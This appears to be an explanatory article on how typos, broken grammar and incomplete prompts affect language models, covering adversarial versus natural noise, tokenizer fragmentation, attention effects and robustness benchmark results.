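# Adversarial examples and noisy or incomplete inputs as training data: do they make language models robust to typos, bad grammar and incomplete prompts?

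## What separates an adversarial example from a merely confusing one

A language model's robustness is the degree to which it keeps giving correct and consistent answers when its input varies. People who use assistants, search tools and booking services built on these models misspell words, drop articles, and leave out things they take for granted. One way to prepare a model for this is to train it on difficult inputs. Some of these are adversarial examples, which are found by searching for inputs that make the model fail. Others are the imperfect text people type every day.

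In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) say the lack of standard definitions is one of the main obstacles to comparing studies. They list resistance to adversarial attacks and handling of noisy user input as separate dimensions of robustness, but add that the dimensions often overlap.

In the older, narrower sense of the term, an adversarial example is an input found by searching for a small change that makes a particular model fail. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how early work on image classifiers had a well-defined task, which was to change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount and make the classifier as wrong as possible. Researchers have since extended the idea to jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get past a model's safeguards. Typos come from honest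 users and raise a different question, for which the older sense is more useful.

Here, "confusing sample" means a training input that is honestly meant but misspelt, ungrammatical or incomplete, and that nobody chose for its effect on the model. The term isn't standard. Researchers more often speak of noise, or of corrupted or perturbed input. A perturbation is any change to an input, such as a swapped letter or a deleted word.

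### One request in five versions

Working at Amazon, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) tested the kind of model that a booking assistant uses. Their paper, *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, illustrates its types of noise with the sentence "book a flight from San Jose to NYC". An assistant could act on this request if it included a day.

| Version | Text | Right response |
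|---|---|---|
| Clean | book a flight from San Jose to NYC on Friday | book the Friday flight |
| Typo | buk a flight from San Jose to NYC on Friday | book the Friday flight |
| Broken grammar | please to booking flight from San Jose to NYC in Friday | book the Friday flight |
| Date missing | book a flight from San Jose to NYC | ask which day |
| Searched one-letter change | book a fligjt from San Jose to NYC on Friday | book the Friday flight |

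The spelling "buk" comes from Krone and colleagues. "Fligjt" is a made-up example in which a program tries one-letter changes on one particular model until it finds this spelling, which makes the model look for a hotel.

A tokenizer cuts each of these requests into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and the model receives those tokens rather than a row of letters. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on a given example. It is often the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6.

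The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if certain numbers changed slightly. In training, those numbers are the model's parameters, and the training program adjusts them to lower the loss. A search for adversarial examples can instead keep the parameters fixed and use the gradient with respect to the token embeddings to find token replacements likely to raise the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

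### Chosen for its effect, or regardless of it

A typo such as "fligjt" for "flight" doesn't depend on the model that receives it, and neither do letter swaps made at random by a noise program. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (2021) describes such changes as depending only on the training example, not on the model or an adversary. A developer can therefore generate them once and use them throughout training. Adversarial examples come from a search for changes that exploit the current model, so the developer has to search again as training alters it.

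The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) applies the same test to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of examples to the training set. Ordinary augmentation does not count as adversarial training because it uses no information about the model. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) treats adversarial training as the form of augmentation in which the alteration is an attack. These usages are compatible because adversarial training does use altered copies, but most altered copies are made without a search.

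In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of deliberately chosen and random token replacements. They picked token positions at random in 300 passages of text, then ran a gradient-guided search for replacements that raised the loss. For each replacement the search made, they built a control with a random token in the same position. On GPT-2, a model from 2019, the average loss on clean text was 3.92. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, it rose to 4.81 for random tokens and 5.38 for searched ones; with up to 30% replaced, it rose to 8.52 and 11.03. The text the model went on to generate also strayed further from its original output after searched replacements. The same ordering held on all six models they tried. Those models are small and old, and swapping whole tokens is a cruder change than a typo, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current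 assistants. But because the controls changed the same positions, the greater harm from searched replacements can't be explained by more changes or more sensitive positions.

A person can select inputs for their effect on a model without malice, as when a developer searches for adversarial examples to train on in order to improve the model. The EU AI Act instead distinguishes by intention. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", while a separate paragraph calls for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets this as a division between unintentional and intentional causes.

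### Whether the right answer is still in the text

A human clerk would correctly book the Friday flight after reading any of four of the five versions in the table. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and still recoverable from the text. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds its tests from changes that meet this condition, including hitting a neighbouring key ("reaspn" for "reason"), swapping two letters ("porblem") and adding fillers such as "um".

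The size of a change does not reliably indicate whether it alters the meaning. Someone who types SJO instead of SJC, the airport code for San Jose in California, has asked for San José in Costa Rica, and a reader can't tell from the text that one letter is wrong. "Please to booking flight" contains more errors but still means "Please book a flight."

Changes found by search must also preserve meaning, since a model that gives a different answer to a different question has not failed. Human readers checked examples from *HotFlip* (2017), an early method for finding damaging one-letter changes, and its letter-level examples rarely altered the meaning of a sentence. Word-level changes were far more likely to do so. Under strict constraints to preserve meaning, the researchers could produce only 41 word-level examples with one or two changes, from 2% of the correctly classified test sentences.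 Much of the work in building adversarial text goes into ensuring that the meaning stays the same, whereas image researchers could largely rely on a limit on how much each pixel may change.

People who collect natural noise need a similar safeguard. Krone and colleagues hired trained annotators to add abbreviations, synonyms and other variants to existing requests. They told the annotators to change only the surrounding phrase ("book a flight from"), not the details the system had to extract, such as city names, so that the correct answer stayed the same.

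The version without a date is different, because a model can't recover "Friday" from a sentence that never contained it, however well it reads bad spelling. That version is an incomplete prompt, a request that lacks information needed to settle which response is right. Whether a prompt is incomplete depends on the task as well as the wording. Krone and colleagues started from the sentence "Book a flight from San Jose to NYC", which was complete for their purposes because their models only had to recognise that the user wanted a flight and label the details the user had given. The same sentence is incomplete for an assistant that is about to buy the ticket, because it doesn't give a date.

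### Typical performance or worst-case performance

A developer who trains on random typos usually wants the model to do well on the errors that most people make most of the time. A developer who trains on adversarial examples wants it to hold up under the most damaging error in some set. These are different goals, average-case and worst-case robustness, and each has its own formula. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give both. In lightly adapted notation, noise training solves

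$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\,\big]\Big]$$

and adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\,\Big]$$

In both, *x* is an input, such as the flight request, and *y* is its correct answer. These pairs come from the distribution *D*, in practice the training set. The model is *f*, its parameters are θ (theta), and "min" over θ means finding the parameters that make what follows as small as possible. The change to the input is δ (delta). For images, *x* + δ adds the change pixel by pixel; for text, it means the edited request. The loss, ℓ, compares the original correct answer with the model's answer to the altered input. 𝔼 means an average.

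The formulas differ inside the outer brackets. In noise training, *r* is a probability distribution over changes, such as one that makes every slip to a neighbouring key equally likely, and the inner 𝔼 averages the loss over changes drawn from it. In adversarial training, Δ (capital delta) is the set of allowed changes, and the "max" keeps only the change in that set with the largest loss.

The flight request shows how much the average and worst-case losses can differ. It has 35 letters, each of which can be replaced with 25 others, so there are 875 one-letter changes. Suppose that all 875 leave the request readable, that the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% after 874 of them, and that "fligjt" lowers this to 1%. If every change is equally likely, the average loss is about 0.11, barely above the 0.105 it would be without "fligjt". The worst-case loss is 4.6. Noise training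 therefore has almost nothing to correct in this model, while adversarial training concentrates on "fligjt" alone.

Robey and colleagues propose a middle course, which is to ignore a small fraction of the changes, ρ (rho), and minimise the largest loss among the rest. They assume that a few rare changes cause a disproportionate share of the drawbacks of worst-case training. With ρ set to 1%, the flight example would score 0.105, because "fligjt" is only one change in 875 and would be ignored. Whether that is acceptable depends on who might type it. Their experiments used pictures of digits and everyday objects, so they support the principle but do not show how well it works on text.

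Worst-case training also depends heavily on which changes the developer includes in Δ. Allowing two letters to change raises the number of variants of the flight request from 875 to more than 370,000, even without deletions or swapped words. Searching such a set is harder in text than in images, partly because text changes in discrete steps, which makes the gradient a less reliable guide.

Both formulas compare the answer to the altered input with the original *y*, so they require *y* to still be right. If the change deletes "on Friday", *y* is no longer right, and training a model to book Friday anyway would teach it to guess. An input with missing information therefore needs a different target response, often a question.

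### When the same text is both

By these definitions, nobody can tell an adversarial example from a confusing sample by looking at it. "Fligjt" is noise if someone mistyped it and adversarial if a search algorithm generated it. Krone and colleagues make this point about "Bo0k". Researchers who attack models use look-alike characters of this kind, but zero is next to O on a keyboard, so a person could easily type it by mistake. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021) tests programs that turn a sentence into a formal database query. One of the adversarial inputs that every parser in the study got wrong asked for a flight "from from toronto", which looks like a slip anyone might make.

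Some researchers deliberately combine realistic typos with adversarial selection. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, generated typos of the kind that users make, placed them in the words that mattered most to a question, and kept the ones most likely to make the model answer wrongly. A single edited character lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 43.7% to 38.6% on school mathematics problems, and eight edits lowered it to 19.2%. Any one of these typos could be an accident, but because they were selected for the harm they did, the figures are closer to what an unlucky user would see than a typical one. Accuracy also dropped notably when Gan and colleagues gave the altered questions to other, larger models. For those models the typos were not strictly adversarial, because they had been selected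 against a different model.

Selection can also be partial. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), a study of shifted and rotated images, the training procedure drew ten random alterations of each image and kept the one the model handled worst. With only one alteration per image, this would be noise training, and drawing more moves it towards adversarial training.

Whether an input counts as adversarial also doesn't determine how much it lowers a model's accuracy. Krone and colleagues put requests entirely in capitals, without searching for changes that would fool the model. On one of their two test sets, a model built on BERT, a language model from 2018, then recognised what the user wanted 23.3% of the time, down from 99.0%. Misspellings lowered its accuracy on the same test set by 0.3 points.

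## What a typo does inside a language model

A typo first affects the tokenizer, before the model computes anything. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is common enough to have its own token. A stray "e" turns it into "youneg". No token matches that string, so the tokenizer splits it into two shorter ones, "you" and "neg", which is called fragmentation. The model then looks up the embeddings of these two tokens instead of the embedding of "young", and the embedding of "you" reflects its ordinary use as a pronoun.

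One wrong letter can change more tokens than a missing word does. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared five families of tokenizers. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Most layers include attention, the step in which each token takes in information from the tokens before it. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of each token *j* up to that point, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

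$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and *o* is what token *i* takes in. The weights add up to 1, so any weight given to "neg" is taken from other words. A typo's fragments can therefore do harm by drawing attention away from words that matter or by passing on the wrong values. A filler such as "um" does little of either, because it adds a familiar token and leaves the tokens of other words unchanged.

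Models often work out the intended word despite a typo. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name a word from its definition ("a young swan" for "cygnet"), using only definitions that each model got right when they were clean. After one stray character was added to the most important word, Google's open model Gemma 2 answered 86% correctly in its 2-billion-parameter version and 95% in its 27-billion one. The researchers then looked for neurons, single units within a layer, that responded to the typo itself and not just to the extra token, by comparing "you / neg" with the correctly spelt but oddly split "y / oung". Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most lowered the small model's accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, whereas switching off random neurons made almost no difference. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons evidently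 help with ordinary reading too and are not a separate spelling corrector.

### From fragments to wrong answers

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues measured how typos affect the accuracy of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems with several steps). They altered 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, putting one wrong key or one letter swap in each, and tested fillers separately. They ran each test on 1,000 questions with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 10% of words altered.

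| | Clean | Wrong keys | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, average of four models | 85.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| PIQA, average | 79.7 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| HellaSwag, average | 61.6 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K, average | 68.6 | 55.7 | 44.4 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 70.9 |
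| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |

Fillers barely lowered accuracy on any benchmark. Zhu and colleagues describe multi-step reasoning as the most vulnerable task, which holds for swapped letters and for heavier damage. With 30% of words altered, average accuracy on GSM8K fell to 19.1% for wrong keys and 11.2% for swaps. But with 10% altered, wrong keys lowered accuracy more on PIQA (16 points) than on GSM8K (13 points).

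They also measured the share of attention that went to the damaged tokens, and call the shift towards them attention diversion. With 10% of words altered by swaps, the share ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 31% in Qwen3.5-9B, and for fillers it never passed 2.5%. Some of this attention would have gone to the same words anyway, since in one check damaged fragments received 12.1% of attention where the original words had received 7.9%. The share can be much higher in individual cases. In one mathematics problem, wrong keys raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the fragments took 67% of the attention in a group of middle layers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 4, a number copied from the problem, instead of 14.

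However, the amount of diverted attention does not predict how much accuracy a model loses. Llama-3.1-8B diverted less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but swapped letters lowered its accuracy several times as much on GSM8K.

Larger models lost less accuracy, but still lost some. Llama-3.3-70B dropped 13 points on GSM8K with swapped letters and 1 point with wrong keys. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, can answer directly or reason at length first. Typos lowered its accuracy more when it reasoned, even though reasoning might have let it notice and correct them. Averaged over the four benchmarks, wrong keys lowered its accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning on. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 points with reasoning off and 8.7 with it on. The researchers suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps,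 but this is a guess, since they had no access to the model's internal workings. The figures are rough because each benchmark contributed only 100 questions. On HellaSwag, swapped letters appeared to raise accuracy with reasoning off, from 83% to 86%.

### Restoring attention, content or both

If a fragment does harm both by drawing attention and by passing on the wrong content, we should be able to undo each effect separately. In a crude first test on 100 GSM8K problems containing wrong-key typos, Zhu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of damaged tokens, about three per problem, with similar ones from nearby in the clean text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text. When they instead reduced attention to tokens with unusual internal states, accuracy fell, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. The model seems to rely on the fragments to reconstruct the original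 word.

A second experiment tested the two repairs separately and together. The researchers ran each model on the clean and misspelt versions of a problem and matched the tokens between them. They then ran the misspelt version again with the attention scores, the embeddings, or both copied from the clean run. They report how much of the accuracy gap between clean and misspelt text each repair closed, as a percentage, so 100% would mean full recovery and a negative figure means that the repair made things worse.

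Swapped letters opened a gap of 34 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Restoring attention alone widened that gap by 41%, while restoring content alone closed 56% of it and restoring both closed 71%. Restoring both also closed 54% of the gap in Mistral-7B and 45% in Gemma-2-9B. Restoring attention alone was reliably harmful in three of the four models. This fits the formula above, because the right weights applied to the wrong values direct the model firmly towards bad information.

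Qwen3.5-9B fits this pattern less well. Restoring both gave −50%, with an uncertainty range from −300% to +18%. Its gap was only 14 points on 100 problems, so changing a few answers would change the percentage a lot. The experiment supports the view that attention and content have to be right together, but only for three small models on one benchmark.

### Whether fragmentation explains the loss

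Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation, not the prompt's extra length, causes the loss of accuracy. To separate the two, they tested Llama-3.1-8B on several versions of 500 GSM8K problems. The model solved 69.4% of the clean problems, which averaged 59 tokens. Accuracy was 68.6% with fillers, which raised the length to 63 tokens, and 66.2% with neutral padding, which raised it to 62 tokens, the same as the misspelt versions. With wrong-key typos, accuracy was 64.2%.

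So length alone does little harm. The evidence that fragmentation causes the rest of the harm is much weaker, since the difference between padding and wrong keys is only ten problems out of 500. Swapped letters fragmented the text as much as wrong keys, yet the model solved 68.2% of those problems, more than it solved with padding. The researchers acknowledge this exception and rely instead on a regression over 4,160 cases that the models had answered correctly without typos. With the change in token count held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 2.84. But the share of words altered in those cases varied from 5% to 30%. Prompts with more fragments usually also have more typos, and the regression did not separate the two effects.

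The losses also vary widely between experiments that should be comparable. All the rows below are for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with 10% of words altered, and the figures are again in per cent.

| Experiment | Problems | Clean | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 1,000, three seeds | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Length control | 500 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Embedding replacement | 100 | 80 | 42 | not tested |
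| Prompt repair | 100 | 81 | 65 | 67 |

Wrong-key typos lowered accuracy by 5 points in one experiment and 38 in another. With 100 problems, chance can move an accuracy near 50% by about 10 points either way, which is not enough to explain that difference. The repair experiments used their own samples and prompt templates, which may affect the results a good deal. Typos consistently lowered accuracy, but no single figure is a reliable measure of how much they affect this model.

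Mistakes made by scanning software, such as confusing similar-looking characters, show more clearly that text can be fragmented without much harm. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K problems containing these mistakes. At the higher of two rates, the mistakes fragmented the problems about three times as much as swapped letters did at the 10% rate. The model still solved 93% of them, compared with 95% on clean text and 79% with swapped letters. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to the familiar pieces that scanning errors produce, and conclude that fragmentation is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

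Their own results on numbers make even "necessary" doubtful. Among GSM8K problems with swapped letters, a correct answer turned wrong 77% of the time when the change hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. A damaged number is usually still a number, and often too short to fragment. Changing 48 to 84 doesn't fragment it but does change the meaning, as SJO for SJC did in the flight request. Part of the loss on GSM8K therefore comes from problems whose correct answer has changed.

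A word with scrambled letters can usually still be identified. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) checked how often scrambling the inner letters of an English word makes it indistinguishable from another, as with "form" and "from". This affected 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus. Given the rest of the sentence unscrambled, BERT picked the right candidate 96.6% of the time. The effect of a typo also depends on where it appears. When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters only in the sentences a mathematics problem depended on, accuracy fell by 21.0 points. The same kind of swaps in an irrelevant sentence of equal length lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance.

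### When the spelling is right but the tokens are wrong

A more direct test is to fragment words without misspelling them. For example, a model can receive "cat" as one token or as "c" and "at". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly split correctly spelt text into smaller tokens than usual and gave it to models that had never trained on such splits. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. When the researchers split the text into single characters, Qwen kept 90.8%.

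On GSM8K, splitting words at random throughout the problem lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 11.7 points, and splitting them into single characters lowered it by 16.0. In the main results of Zhu and colleagues, typos in only a tenth of the words lowered the same model's score by 18.0 points for wrong keys and 27.8 for swaps. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts. Even so, fragmentation seems unlikely to be the main cause, since fragmenting far more of the text does less harm. Unlike splitting, a typo changes a word's letters or their order.

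*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how models use those letters. The researchers fed models single characters and checked whether the internal states came to resemble the embeddings of the original words. In Gemma-2-9B, they could recover up to 97% of the original tokens this way. When they blocked attention between the characters of the same word in the early layers, fewer words reappeared and accuracy fell. Removing the rebuilt words from the internal states also lowered accuracy, so the model was using them.

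This ability comes from training and varies between models and languages. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through training and measured how far its internal state for an unusual split was from its state for the usual one. The distance shrank during training, except in the final layer, where it grew. Typos showed a similar pattern. Smaller models can perform badly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B lost 36 points on easy science questions cut into characters, while Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) found the largest losses in languages that tokenizers already cut into many pieces.

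Fragmentation makes a misspelt word harder for a model to process, especially if the model is weak or the tokenizer handles the language poorly, but the wrong letters themselves seem to do at least as much damage. Tao and colleagues' findings are compatible with this. Among changes that disturbed the same number of tokens, altering words moved a model's internal representation about three times as far as altering letters. The number of disturbed tokens doesn't capture how a change affects the meaning.

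### Repairs that failed

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways to recover the accuracy lost to typos without retraining the model. Most of these tests used Llama-3.1-8B and 100 questions per condition, with 10% of words altered. When the typos were wrong keys, an ordinary spelling checker led to three more correct answers on BoolQ and two more on GSM8K. When they were swapped letters, it led to one fewer on BoolQ and four fewer on GSM8K. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Warning the model that the prompt might contain errors lowered accuracy in all four conditions.

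Asking the model to rewrite the prompt before answering produced eight more correct answers on GSM8K with wrong-key typos and no more with swapped letters. On BoolQ with wrong-key typos, it lowered accuracy from 73% to 13%, which the researchers attribute to rewriting that changed the passage. Guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so many of the outputs were probably not usable answers. When the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did the rewriting, accuracy on BoolQ with wrong-key typos rose from 72% to 80%, and results in the other three conditions did not change.

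They also built a detector that looked for rare words, improbable tokens and heavy fragmentation. It found misspelt words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81 (a measure that combines the share of typos caught with the share of alarms that were right). The correction step was weaker. It restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time and never produced a reliable gain in eight combinations of model and benchmark. A wrong correction can be worse than the typo, because a fluent but mistaken word gives the model no sign of an error. If a typo changes a number, the text contains nothing that could be used to recover the original.

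### Cutting the text differently

A developer can also choose a tokenizer that typos disrupt less. Existing models are hard to compare on this because they also differ in training data and size. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. They tested the models on simple completions such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers had altered in realistic ways in five languages, along with some mathematics and science questions.

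Averaged over every kind of alteration, the models lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy on clean text. The best result came from the model that used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with a modest vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, built from English text only. The researchers suspect that it helps to split a word the same way with or without a space or capital letter. But that model was less accurate on clean text.

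Another option is to drop the vocabulary and read bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter is one byte, so one wrong letter changes one unit and leaves the neighbouring units unchanged. In *TokSuite*, the byte-reading model lost 4% of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, against an average of 11%. It did little better than average on English "noise", the category that includes typos and scanning errors, losing 14% against 15%. Altıntaş and colleagues found average losses of 26%, 26% and 22% in models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and conclude that tokenizer design matters more than model size. They note that noise was the exception, so size may matter more for typos than that conclusion implies.

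Other comparisons favour small units more clearly. Tao and colleagues gave four models the same further training and then replaced 10% of characters at random, which damages far more words than most people would mistype. The character-level model kept 70% of its performance on judging whether sentences mean the same thing, while the three models with ordinary tokens kept 49% to 55%. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model solved fewer clean coding problems than a token-based one (26.2% against 32.9%) but more perturbed ones (18.7% against 14.9%). The largest differences came from changes to spacing and indentation, so the result is weaker evidence about misspelt words.

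A smaller change is to keep the tokens but add their spelling to the embedding. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, gave each of the 256 possible bytes its own embedding. They combined the embeddings of a token's first 16 bytes in a way that records their order, then averaged the result with the token's usual embedding. In a model with roughly 800 million parameters, accuracy at counting letters in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, with almost no extra computation. In principle this should help with typos, since the embedding of "neg" would then carry some trace of the letters it shares with "young". But better letter counting doesn't establish that a model is better at understanding misspelt requests.

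Processing text as bytes takes more computation because the sequences are several times longer than with tokens. Most recent byte-level models save time by grouping bytes into word-like units inside the model. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) found that grouping loses part of the benefit of working on bytes. On tasks such as inserting or swapping letters when asked, a model that worked on bytes throughout averaged 76.6%, and the grouped design closest to recent models averaged 54.9%. An ordinary token-based model averaged 39.7% but ran 3.6 times as fast as the pure byte model.

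Developers can convert an existing model to byte-level input instead of training one from scratch. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted Llama-3.2 3B by training a byte-level version to imitate it. The conversion lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 56.0% to 51.8%, and its score on HellaSwag from 73.7% to 71.2%. A developer would have to weigh this loss on clean prompts against any gain on misspelt ones.

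## How much current models lose to typos and bad grammar

Whether a more robust tokenizer is worth losing a few points of accuracy on clean text depends on how much performance a model loses when prompts are imperfect. Researchers report that loss in several ways, and the same result can look mild or serious depending on which they use.

### Four measures of the loss

Suppose a model answers three questions, each in a clean version, a version with typos and a version without small words such as "the" and "of". A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

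| | Clean | Typos | No small words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% | 56% |

The absolute drop is the difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the clean accuracy. Leaving out small words lowers this model's accuracy by 33 points, a relative drop of 50%. The same absolute drop is a larger relative drop for a weaker model, since 10 points is 11% of a clean accuracy of 90% but 25% of a clean accuracy of 40%.

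The drop in accuracy is zero by either measure, because the model scores 67% with and without typos. But two of the three answers changed. Question 2 went from right to wrong, and question 3 went from wrong to right. The share of answers that flip, also 67% here, includes changes that cancel out in the average.

The fourth measure separates hard questions from unstable ones. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance of a model's results into two parts:

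$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{sensitivity to wording}}$$

Here *Y* is the 1 or 0 in the table, *D* is the question and *P* is the version. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean. The nine results have a mean of 5/9 and a variance of 0.247. The difficulty term is the variance of the three question averages (1, 1/3 and 1/3), which is 0.099. The sensitivity term is the average of the variances within each row (0, 0.222 and 0.222), which is 0.148. Romanou and colleagues define a model's brittleness score as the sensitivity term's share of the total variance, which is 60% here.

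A model can have a high brittleness score and still lose little accuracy. If a model answered 990 of 1,000 questions correctly in all three versions and the other ten correctly in two of the three, its brittleness score would be 67%, although its average accuracy would be 99.7%. The score also rises if researchers choose harsher changes. Romanou and colleagues treat the score as an upper bound because they ran each prompt only once, and some answers might have changed on a second run with the same wording.

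### Results from Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, altered six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested six open models and two commercial ones from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results probably understate what it can do. The typo program gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than most people's, but did not change equations.

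To check that the questions still had the same answers, three experts compared originals with altered versions, 35 pairs for each combination of benchmark and change. They focused on the four changes most likely to destroy meaning (typos, missing small words, merged words and split words). GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs and found only five that had lost crucial information, for example because a split had broken up "greater than". It agreed with the experts 94% of the time. This is good evidence that the answers were still recoverable, although a judge that sees both versions has an easier job than a model that sees only the altered one.

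The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six benchmarks, and the points that each model lost.

| | Clean | Typos | No small words | Runs of extra spaces | Split words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
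| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 6.3 |

GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B both lost 9.3 points to typos, but this was 13% of GPT-5's clean score and 21% of Llama's.

Romanou and colleagues report that, averaged over six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos and GPT-5 lost 9.3. On MMLU alone, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2%. Typos were the worst of six word-level changes for GPT-5, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most, 6.5 points, to extra spaces. The models' worst losses, 6.5 and 9.3 points, therefore don't show how they compare on typos.

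Six benchmarks are also a small sample. When the researchers resampled them, the 95% range for the loss from each model's worst change was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's loss may have little to do with spelling, since it lost 3.7 points when a program put spaces around punctuation and 4.6 to 5.7 points when another model paraphrased the questions in correct English. Opus lost at most 0.4 points from either of these changes.

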